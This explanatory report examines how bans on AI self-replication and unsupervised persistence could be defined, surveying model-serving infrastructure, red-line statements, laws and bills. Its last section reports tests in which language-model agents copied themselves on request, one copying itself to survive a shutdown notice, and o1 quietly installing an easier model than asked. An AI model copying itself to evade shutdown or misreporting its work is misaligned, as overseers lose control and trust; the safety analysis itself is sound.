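# Defining prohibited AI self-replication and unsupervised persistence

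## What gets copied when an AI system is deployed?

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a new working copy of itself. Unsupervised persistence means that a system keeps running, or arranges for a restart, after its task, its permission or its supervision has ended. Many proposals would forbid one or both, on the grounds that people may be unable to switch off a program that can spread and keep itself going. Such a ban is hard to write because ordinary computing also involves copying programs and keeping them running, which hardly anyone wants to outlaw. A company that offers a chatbot to the public runs one model on many machines at once, adds machines when traffic rises, and keeps spare copies in case a building burns down.

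To distinguish dangerous copying from routine copying, we first need to identify what can be copied. The term "AI system" covers several things that can be copied separately.

### The parts of a running system

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, which produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. The weights are a file that can sit unused on a disk for years, and anyone who has it can run the model. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (Liu and Hu, 2026) gives sizes of 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and 140 gigabytes for one with 70 billion.

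The file needs a serving process, a program that reads the weights into the memory of a graphics chip (a GPU) and then waits for requests. Engineers call one such process, together with its loaded weights, a replica. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) lists the steps in starting one: a container (a sealed bundle of software) starts, the runtime initialises, the weights load, and the program plans its memory use and warms up. According to Liu and Hu, this takes two to ten minutes, compared with seconds for an ordinary web server. Operators therefore keep some replicas running for many people to share, rather than starting a new one for each question.

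Each of those shared uses is an instance, meaning one conversation or job with its own context. (Cloud engineers also use "instance" to mean a server, which often causes confusion.) In a test on real hardware, Liu and Hu let up to 32 requests run through one replica at the same time. All 32 used the same weights, and the server kept them apart by holding a separate working record of the text so far for each. The server may discard even that record between messages. In *From Text to Life*, a survey that connects language models with research on artificial life, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) observe that these models are inactive until something calls them. A conversation that its user has left is therefore just saved text, and the next message can resume it on a different server.

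An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The software that supplies the tools and the loop is called the scaffold. It also gives the model a prompt, which contains standing instructions, and often a memory, which contains notes from earlier work. The scaffold, prompt and memory are ordinary code and text, tiny next to the weights, but they hold much of what makes one agent different from another. Someone who copies only these three can connect them to the same model through the developer's paid service and have practically the same agent, without copying any weights. Someone who copies only the weights gets the model without its instructions or memory. Whether either person has copied "the system" depends on how that term is defined.

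The remaining copies are checkpoints and backups, which are stored but not running. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Backups are duplicates of the finished weights that a company keeps in more than one place.

### One request, from keyboard to answer

*DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google spreads traffic over its models, including the Gemini models. Suppose that someone in Lyon types a question. It travels to the nearest "cell", a cluster of machines, where a program called a root router has reports, only milliseconds old, on how busy each cell is. The root router forwards the question to the cell estimated to handle it best. This may not be the nearest cell, because for a question that takes minutes to answer, waiting in a queue adds more delay than travelling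 farther. European rules can also limit the choice by requiring that personal data stay within the European Union. In the chosen cell, a leaf router compares the queues at a few servers and sends the question to one of them. The two routers together add less than a millisecond. The server already has the weights in memory, so it works on the new question alongside others in progress, and the answer goes back to Lyon.

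Nothing on this path copies the model. The question moved, and the weights stayed put.

Google's traffic rises and falls every day, with higher peaks on weekdays than at weekends, and a separate management system adds or removes replicas to match. Balseiro and colleagues say that this system works over minutes or hours because the weights take so long to load, and that servers often run above 90 per cent of capacity at the start of a surge, before the new replicas are ready. Together, the replicas serve thousands of separate model addresses and millions of requests a second, on millions of chips in hundreds of cells.

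Software that changes the number of replicas in this way is called an autoscaler, and its rule can be very simple. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running services on clusters of machines, multiplies the number of ready replicas by the measured load, divides by the target load, and rounds up. If ten replicas are ready, each has a load of twelve requests, and the target is eight, the result is fifteen, so five more start. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) gives the settings for a small commercial service that labels the grammar in corrected sentences. Its autoscaler targets four open requests per server, can run between one and eight servers, and waits ten minutes between steps up and twenty between steps down. Before launch, the engineers replayed a load that rose to a peak and then fell. The service added servers, held its capacity for a while, and shrank back to one server,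 all without human intervention.

Newer autoscalers add replicas before the load arrives. Liu and Hu tested one that predicts demand at the time a new replica would be ready and starts the replica in advance. On a real cluster, 3.7 per cent of answers began too late, compared with 63.5 per cent under a purely reactive rule. A ban that allowed only the copies needed for current work would prohibit this, even though it is good engineering.

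### Noon and midnight

A hypothetical company offers one model with 7 billion weights, small enough for one GPU to hold a full copy. It receives 2,000 requests a second at noon and 400 at midnight. Each replica handles 20 requests a second, roughly the maximum that Liu and Hu use for a model of this size, based on a simulator calibrated against measurements on real chips. Each request takes 1.5 seconds, and each user sends one message a minute. The scaffold runs on ordinary servers that each handle 200 requests a second. The company stores the released weights in four places and has kept ten checkpoints, each in two places.

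The number of replicas is the number of requests per second divided by 20. The number of requests in progress is that rate multiplied by the seconds each request takes, which at noon is 2,000 × 1.5, or 3,000. The number of open conversations is 60 times the rate, since each user sends one message every 60 seconds.

| What exists | Noon | Midnight | What creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files of the released weights | 4 | 4 | Staff and backup software |
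| Stored checkpoints | 20 | 20 | Training software |
| Replicas (weights loaded and running) | 100 | 20 | Autoscaler |
| Servers running the scaffold | 10 | 2 | Autoscaler |
| Requests in progress | 3,000 | 600 | Users |
| Open conversations (instances) | 120,000 | 24,000 | Users |

Every open conversation also includes its own copy of the company's prompt. The number of copies of this AI at noon could defensibly be put at 4, 24, 100, 3,000 or 120,000, depending on what counts as a copy.

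In one modest service running one small model, the autoscaler loads 80 more copies of the weights between midnight and noon, a little over a terabyte in all, and erases them by the next midnight. If this happens every day, the company creates and deletes about 29,000 running copies of its model a year.

The replica count also depends on the length of requests far more than the table suggests. A replica can handle twenty requests a second only when questions and answers are short. For planning, Liu and Hu assume that a replica can read 8,000 tokens a second and write 500. Their autoscaler calculates how many replicas are needed for reading and how many for writing, and uses the larger number. They generated their test traffic from records of a commercial platform run by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where the average request had 622 tokens of input and 244 of output. With requests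 of that length, writing becomes the bottleneck, and the noon traffic of 2,000 requests a second needs 976 replicas (2,000 times 244, divided by 500) instead of 100. (The same calculation gives eight replicas for 15 requests a second, the peak rate in their own experiment, and eight is also the fixed number that did best there in hindsight.) So the company could have about ten times as many running copies of its model just because the answers got longer, with no increase in users. Whether a company exceeded a legal ceiling on running copies would mostly depend on changes of this kind.

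### How much of this goes on

Real services are larger and messier than the invented one. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) publishes a full year of records from a commercial platform that runs models for other people. The paper calls the platform CompanyX, but the data set carries the name of Chutes, where two of the researchers work. From April 2025 to April 2026 the platform answered 6.12 billion requests with 9,174 different models. The records distinguish 875,921 serving instances, in the engineers' sense of processes with a model loaded. That averages about 95 instances per model and 7,000 requests per instance, but a few popular models must account for a large part of the total, since even at the peak only a little over 400 models saw any use on a given day. A regulator looking for one bad copy at this little-known company would be searching among nearly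 900,000 starts in a year.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These are instances, so the figure does not mean 30,000 loaded copies of Claude. If 32 of them shared each replica, as in the small-model test above, fewer than a thousand replicas would be enough, though the true ratio for a model of Claude's size may be quite different. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, measured agent use in hours and found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents and is probably an extreme case. Its description of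 itself as a possible leading indicator seems fair. Running tens of thousands of instances at once is now routine inside one firm.

### Copies that nobody can count

The discussion so far assumes that an operator could, with some effort, list its copies of the model. This assumption fails for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and other people then decide where the model runs.

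The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, for example, hosted 3,922 public models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, which other companies had developed and released. It also hosted 5,252 private models that individual users had uploaded for restricted use. Some of these were fine-tuned, meaning that the user had trained a published model further and so changed its weights. In their hardware test, university researchers Liu and Hu ran up to four copies of a Qwen model developed by Alibaba. Alibaba played no part in starting those copies and had no means of stopping them.

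A website's download count records only transfers from that site. One person may download a file once and put it on five hundred machines, while another downloads it fifty times for automatic tests and deletes it each time. Copies that people share directly are not counted. The developer of a published model therefore does not know how many copies exist or where they are, even if the model has never taken any action of its own. A rule that made developers answerable for every copy of their weights would in effect ban publishing these models.

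### "No AI system may copy itself"

If a legislature enacted those six words and a court read them literally, the result would depend on what the court took "AI system" to mean.

If "system" means the weights, the rule forbids nothing, because weights are a file and a file can't act. If it means the whole deployed service, including the scaffold, routers and autoscaler, the service copies itself whenever another replica loads, and the company in the example breaks the law eighty times in one morning. A court could well choose the second reading, because "system" ordinarily includes the machinery around the core.

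It is also unclear what "itself" covers. Nisioti and colleagues define system-level self-replication as a system making a copy of itself or of its components. If copying components counts, then so do nightly backups and prompt caching. Servers keep recently processed prompts in memory to avoid reprocessing them, and when a load balancer spreads similar requests over many servers, the same prompt ends up in many caches. The survey also treats agents that start "siblings" (usually called subagents) to share a task as an early form of self-replication. It recognises a looser, pattern-level kind too, in which a system duplicates its outputs or behaviours, such as when memes written by models spread through social networks. This classification is reasonable for studying artificial life, but a prohibition based on it would cover a model-written joke that many people share.

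The same six words are also too narrow. They don't cover a model that gets a person or another program to do the copying, a model that copies some other model (which might be just as unwelcome), or a single copy that never multiplies but fails to stop.

### Who or what starts a copy

Most people who read the literal rule would object that it was obviously not meant to cover autoscalers. They have in mind copying that the model causes, and applying that standard requires distinguishing three cases.

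A human can copy a model by giving a command, as when an engineer puts a new model on forty servers or a student downloads one to a laptop. Infrastructure software, such as the autoscaler or the nightly backup, copies a model when a rule that somebody wrote in advance triggers it, and the same rule would treat a database the same way. A model copies by its own action when it produces an output that the scaffold carries out as a command, and that command duplicates some part of the system. As a rough test, if the copy would have appeared without the model's output, the model did not start it.

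The test works well on clear examples but less well on the work that agents now do routinely. Anthropic sorts sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by what the user wants done. One category is operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, and another includes orchestrating other agents. When an engineer asks such an agent to put online a service that runs on a copy of the agent's own model, the model issues the command that carries out the engineer's idea. The copy would not have been made at that time without the model's output, but this is still a person using a tool.

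An agent can also cause copying more subtly, by increasing load. In the invented company, each replica handles about 30 requests at a time. If an agent sends 300 requests at once, perhaps because it has split a large job into pieces, it creates enough work for ten replicas, and the autoscaler starts them. The agent issued no command to copy anything, but by the test above it caused ten new copies of the model. Calling this "infrastructure" therefore requires a reason other than causation, such as that the agent was not trying to create the copies, or that the operator had set the limits beforehand.

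The scaffold can also change which class an act belongs to. Nisioti and colleagues point out that self-replication and similar properties in language-model agents are currently mostly hard-coded by programmers rather than emerging from the agents. If a scaffold always splits a job into four and starts four subagents, a programmer made that choice, whereas another scaffold might let the model choose the number. The two scaffolds look alike from outside and may differ by only a line of code.

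Records help with part of this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic screens every action of the agents on the internal platform before it takes effect, and that in August the monitor covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. An operator with such a system could identify the commands that start a server or move a file of weights, and tell which came from an agent. The operator would have more trouble with the 300 requests, each of which is innocent on its own.

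The human case is also less clear-cut than it looks. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People in that position will approve some things unread. If an agent proposes a deployment in the middle of a long plan and a tired employee approves the plan, the log will show that a human started the copy.

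## What do current proposals and laws say about self-replication?

Every serious proposal qualifies the six-word ban from the previous section, usually with a word such as "autonomously" or a phrase about human approval. Proposals also differ in whether they forbid a system to copy itself or forbid anyone to build a system that could. Explicit bans on copying appear mainly in non-binding statements, while most laws and bills address self-replication indirectly or not at all.

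### Red lines without legal force

The best-known wording comes from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits that AI development should never cross. Under one of them, no system should be "able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a model that trained an equally capable model would also break it.

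The rule covers what a system is "able to" do, so a model could violate it without ever having copied anything. This wording may have been deliberate, since the same list words its limit on power-seeking as a ban on taking certain actions. But what a model is able to do depends on what it has access to. A model that can reach its own weights and a spare server may be able to copy itself, while the same model behind an ordinary chat window has access to neither. The statement does not specify whether to judge the model alone or together with its access.

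The exception is also narrow because it requires both approval and assistance. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to deploy a service that runs on the agent's own model. The engineer has approved the copying, but if the agent does all the work, no human has assisted, and on a literal reading the agent has broken the rule. The scientists probably did not mean to prohibit this, though they may have wanted a human to take part in every act of copying, which would be much stricter than requiring the agent to ask first.

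The sentence addresses AI systems, but the enforcement part of the statement applies to people, because an AI system can't be fined or imprisoned. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. Developers, not regulators, would therefore bear the burden of proof. Showing that a model can't copy itself is hard, because a model that fails to do so in a test may succeed later with a better scaffold. The list also forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other lines, so a model that hid its ability to copy itself would break two rules.

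Governments adopted similar but weaker language two months later. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. They said this might happen through autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, obtains the resources to keep running, and adjusts to obstacles without human help. They limited this concern to cases without explicit human approval *or* permission. The engineer's agent would cause no concern under that wording, because permission is enough even if nobody assists. The ministers described a risk and agreed to work on the thresholds at which it would become severe, but they did not prohibit anything.

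The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article to which nine members of the forum's council on the future of AI contributed, proposes a rule against the act itself: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The article's introduction, however, calls the same example "unauthorized self-replication", which covers different cases. If an operator lets an agent start more copies of itself whenever the agent judges that it is too busy, the copying is autonomous but authorized, so only the first wording prohibits it. If a thief directs a model, step by step, to send its weights to the thief's server, the copying is unauthorized but hardly autonomous, so only the second wording covers it.

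The article also says that its red lines on behaviour are meant to hold whether or not the action serves a human request. This complicates both readings, because the thief's instructions would then be no defence, and the operator's might not be either.

The contributors want a good red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable and universal, and they admit that some of their nine examples fall short. They discuss how hard it is to define advice on weapons, defamation and discrimination, but not self-replication, which fails their standard of clarity at least as badly. The small company in the previous section had anywhere from 4 to 120,000 copies of its model at noon, depending on what counted as a copy. Self-replication is also hard to call obviously unacceptable, since most copying of models is harmless. The contributors stress that listing a line does not mean they want regulators to adopt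 it, so it would be unfair to read their sentence on self-replication as a finished rule.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched in 2025, urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not mention replication. It lets governments choose the red lines, asking only that they build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. An agreement built this way could include a ban on self-replication. The open wording probably made the call easier to sign, but it doesn't help drafters define what to prohibit.

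*A Narrow Path*, a policy plan published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, is more specific. Among other measures, it would prohibit AI systems capable of breaking out of their environment. Like the Beijing statement, it restricts an ability, but that ability is escape rather than replication. A model could escape to an outside server without leaving a copy behind, and it could also fill its own company's servers with copies without escaping.

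### The laws already in force

Among laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming self-replication as a danger. Recital 110 lists risks that international discussions have identified in general-purpose models, including models copying themselves or training other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duties. The Act's articles do, and they require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

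In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions self-replication as a possible source, along with self-improvement, deception and power-seeking. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control for each model in the group and judge whether it is acceptable.

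This approach avoids most of the trouble with the literal ban. An autoscaler that loads 80 more replicas before noon poses no risk of loss of control, so the developer has no reason to report it or ask permission, and European law needs no exception for it. But a model's ability to copy itself is also allowed, as long as the developer has assessed the resulting risk and reduced it enough. The developer first judges how much ability is too much, and the Commission's AI Office checks that judgement afterwards.

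California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It does not mention replication, but it lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way such an incident could happen.

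Self-copying could count as evasion, but the reporting duty depends mainly on harm. Developers must report a loss of control, or the unauthorized removal of a model's weights, if either leads to death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to a stranger's server and hurt nobody, neither provision would apply. The developer would have to report the copying only if it met another test, such as if the model deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the model quietly copied itself using access it already had, that might not qualify, although regulators would surely want to know about it.

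### The American bills

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently prohibit superintelligence (broadly, AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could disempower humanity) and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which the bill lists six.

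Press accounts of Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence name five of its six listed capabilities, and replication is not among the five. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason magazine in November 2026, names the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Neither account names the sixth. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention replication, and neither does their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

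Some of the five would still cover some copying. A model that broke into a company's network and installed itself there would show the capacity to hack. Copying itself with passwords its operator had given it would not show that capacity, and it would not count as the model modifying its own functions either, because an exact copy changes nothing. A prosecutor might try the general definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. But a copy is no more intelligent than its original, so the prosecutor would have to argue that many copies working together are more intelligent, or that they speed up research. Naming self-replication in the text would seem a more direct way to prohibit it.

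Casar told reporters that his and Sanders' bill to ban AI superintelligence targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Replication and self-improvement are often mentioned together, as in the Beijing statement, but a system can do either without the other.

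The sponsors' definition of superintelligence also changed while they were presenting the bill. In the one-page summary released with their first announcement on 3 September, the term covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September instead refers to systems that exceed human performance in "most domains". Both versions also include systems able to disempower humanity. A system's ability to spread beyond human control could be evidence that it meets this last criterion, but would not be an offence in itself.

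The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it was still in committee in the autumn. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

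Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is less far along. On 29 September 2026 it was a plan, known from a summary Khanna had given to CNBC. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that, without human involvement, alter their main goals, their containment or the means of switching them off. Both bans would last until the government had set safeguards and a new agency had given its approval. The reported provisions include no rule against copying. The closest is a requirement for controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet. Like the rule in *A Narrow Path*, it covers leaving rather than copying. A model that escaped through an existing gap would not obviously have altered its containment, so the ban on doing so might not apply even where the required controls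 had failed.

Khanna's summary is clearer about who would be held responsible for a violation. Employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The statements on red lines do not address people who enable a model to self-replicate.

According to the outline in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), other American bills concentrate on audits, shutting systems down, or tracking them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Its guidelines would direct organisations on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. These measures would not limit copying, but any such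 limit would need something like them, because an operator that can't find its agents can't tell whether they have multiplied.

### A British draft that defines "independently"

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the most carefully drafted of these proposals, but it also leaves replication off its main list. ControlAI wrote it for the British Parliament with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's undated page *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a draft that supportive lawmakers would soon introduce.

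The draft defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It names four "precursor skills" whose growth would suggest that such a system is near: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system with these skills could break into computers or earn the money to rent them, and it could persuade people to help. The list therefore covers much of what a system would need to spread on its own initiative, and the only step it omits is making the copy.

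A minister could add self-replication by regulation if Parliament approved. Developers would then have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid materially improving a model's ability to self-replicate. Work designed to improve that ability would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A laboratory that trained a model to copy itself in order to study the danger could commit this offence, because the draft rules out research for other purposes as a defence.

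The draft's definition of "independently" may be its most useful part for a future ban on replication. A system has one of these skills independently if the human part in using it is nominal or perfunctory, or if people only provide resources, access or execution at the system's direction. The human involvement only has to fall short of meaningful control over the important steps. The tired employee who approves an agent's long plan unread would probably count as perfunctory. A person who rents a server because a model asked for one would be acting at the system's direction. The Beijing statement's phrase "explicit human approval" does not clearly address either case.

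The draft also makes automating AI research a separate offence. This covers activities meant to let AI systems design, train or test other systems while choosing the aims or methods themselves, unless a person has approved those choices before each important stage. Training a successor could fall under this offence, but loading an existing model onto another machine would not, because that involves no research.

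The draft does not forbid the system to make copies of itself, but its penalties do cover copies. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model's weights and "any copy, derivative, or backup". The clause that sets fines for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so the draft needs more proofreading.

### Forbidding the act or forbidding the ability

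The table sorts the texts by what they would prohibit.

| Text | Forbids an act of copying? | Forbids a system able to copy itself? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Not separately | Yes, unless copying needs human approval and assistance | Scientists' statement, 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | No, treats the ability as a risk | Government statement, not binding, 2024 |
| World Economic Forum | Yes, if autonomous | No | Article, not a proposal for regulation |
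| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Petition, 2025 |
| *A Narrow Path* | No | Only systems able to break out of their environment | Policy plan, 2024 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | No, developers must assess and reduce the risk | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In force since January 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None reported | Not among the five traits reported | In committee, autumn 2026 |
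| Human Control Over AI Act | None reported | None reported | Planned, September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | No | Not among the four named skills, but a minister could add it | Draft |

One advantage of banning the act of self-replication is that a violation requires an event, so investigators can look for evidence such as a command in a log or a file on a server. They still have to determine who or what started the copy, and they can begin only after it exists. By then, the copy may be on a machine that nobody can identify, and a fine would not recover it.

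A ban on the ability to self-replicate would let a regulator act earlier, by testing a model before release. But that ability consists largely of ordinary skills that customers pay coding agents for, such as moving large files, starting servers and installing software. An agent that can put a customer's model online can probably do the same with its own if it can access the weights, and anyone can access the weights of an open-weight model. A strict reading of the Beijing rule might therefore prohibit most good coding agents. To avoid that, a regulator would have to test the model together with the access its operator gives it. The result would then apply only to that deployment, and a change of permissions could make a lawful system illegal.

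### Would a ban on abilities reach today's systems?

Schlangen makes a closely related objection to the Sanders-Casar bill in Reason. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the precursor traits, including for use inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors claim in their press release that existing models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today, based on what the systems could do rather than any harm they have done. The criminal penalties, which run to 20 years in prison, would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

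As support, Schlangen cites an early November estimate from the non-profit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" is not open to similar dispute.

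The bill's wording leaves a little room for interpretation. Automating a process can mean doing all of it or only parts of it, and the thousands of agents working on research and engineering at Anthropic still work alongside human staff. A court could decide that the bill covers only a system that replaces the researchers. But the wording Schlangen quotes does not require that reading, and a company whose executives risked prison would be unwise to rely on it.

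The sponsors have not quite answered the objection. On the day they introduced the bill, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reports, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. But that remark concerns the pause, which is separate from the ban on precursor traits. In the press release, he promised that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" supports the narrower reading, but "immediately halt" suggests the broader one, since a law can halt only something that already exists. Casar may accept that the bill would prohibit some current systems.

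In a podcast interview released on 11 November, before Schlangen's article appeared, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the existing bill. A shorter bill based on that one would drop much of its content but keep the trait that Schlangen objects to most.

Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is probably true of a chatbot built on a weak model. The bill could still prohibit the leading companies' chatbots, because the same weights can answer a student's question in one scaffold and run experiments in another, and a ban on possessing a system with a forbidden capacity could apply to both.

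A legislator could address replication by adding "the capacity to copy itself" as a further trait. This would ban products already on sale if current models can copy themselves well enough, and would otherwise be a precaution against future systems.

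## Have AI systems already replicated themselves in tests?

In laboratory tests, several language models, including some already in use, have set up a second, working copy of themselves when researchers told them to. None of them had to take its weights from a well-guarded server, find a machine on the open internet, pay for it and stay there unnoticed. Whether one such success counts as self-replication depends on how many of these steps the definition includes.

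### Copying on request

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They counted an attempt as successful if the running system, without human help, created another with the same functionality that kept running separately from the first. Both the model and its scaffold had to be running at the end, so copying the files alone did not count.

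This definition also limited Pan and colleagues to testing models whose weights they could store themselves. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 reaches its model through OpenAI's service, so a copy of the agent would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched the model off. Pan and colleagues did not regard such a copy as separate.

The researchers told each system ten times to replicate itself as a running instance on the same machine. Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five times, and neither ever refused. These results show that both systems can replicate themselves, but ten trials each are too few to show that Qwen is better at it than Llama. In some earlier trials, with compressed versions of the models, a system also copied itself to a second machine on a local network.

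The researchers made the task fairly easy. The system started in a folder that contained its weights, its scaffold and ready-made programs for starting both, on a machine with enough GPUs for two systems. The published log of one successful trial shows that the scaffold also reminded the model never to give up, so any conclusion about the model's own persistence should be cautious. Even so, Llama failed to work out how to proceed in three of its trials. For instance, it did not identify that the copy needed a running model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault, which ended the attempt.

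In a further demonstration, the researchers told a system to replicate itself and pass the same order to its replica, which worked at least once with each model. In another, they added code that responded to a shutdown signal by ordering the system to replicate before it stopped. The original stopped and the copy survived. Because a person wrote that code, the test shows how someone could make a system hard to stop, not that the system resisted being stopped.

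The group's follow-up, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models. The working definition stayed much the same but specified that the copy must run on a device the system "has access to". This device was a separate container on the same physical server, with its own GPU. The agent had to log in to the container using details included in the instruction. The researchers call this step "resource acquisition", although it tested whether the agent could use a password, not whether it could obtain one. They also left some necessary software off the container's list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing and add it.

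Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Two of them, built on Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a good personal computer, also succeeded. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, replicated more often, with a correlation of 0.69. This general pattern is more believable than any one figure, because the paper gives the number of successful systems as nine in places and the small model's success rate as both 10 and 30 per cent.

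Pan and colleagues also describe a case of copying "without explicit instructions". They gave one system a notice that it would be permanently shut down and replaced because of its self-replication risk, and asked it to analyse the notice and try to keep the system running through the upgrade. The system copied itself to another device. They call this decision "spontaneous", which seems too strong, because the notice had already mentioned replication and an order to keep running through a permanent shutdown leaves few other options. For someone drafting a ban, the case is more troubling than the main experiment because an operator could easily give an instruction like that without meaning to authorize a copy.

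### Testing the steps separately

An earlier set of tests, published by METR in 2023, contained twelve tasks for measuring progress towards autonomous replication and adaptation. The Fudan follow-up describes the three that concerned replication, none of which required the agent to copy itself. In one, the agent received an account with a cloud provider and had to install GPT-J, an older open-weight model, on a rented server. In the others, it had to write a simple agent that used OpenAI's service, and make that agent start again whenever its machine restarted. Agents at the time could write code and recover from some mistakes, but they also got stuck in loops, made unrealistic plans and misdiagnosed errors.

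OpenAI and Google DeepMind later built similar tasks around Mistral 7B, another small open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that its o1 models failed the main tasks, partly because in some attempts they quietly installed an easier model than the one requested. Both companies measured whether a model could do the kind of work that replication requires by asking it to install a different model. Pan and colleagues argue that their own task is more serious because it produces a copy of the whole system, which can copy itself again, unlike a bare copy of Mistral 7B.

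RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. Its 20 families of tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The score gives credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it can overstate the model's chances in practice, because a bank that has caught nine false identities may refuse to consider a tenth.

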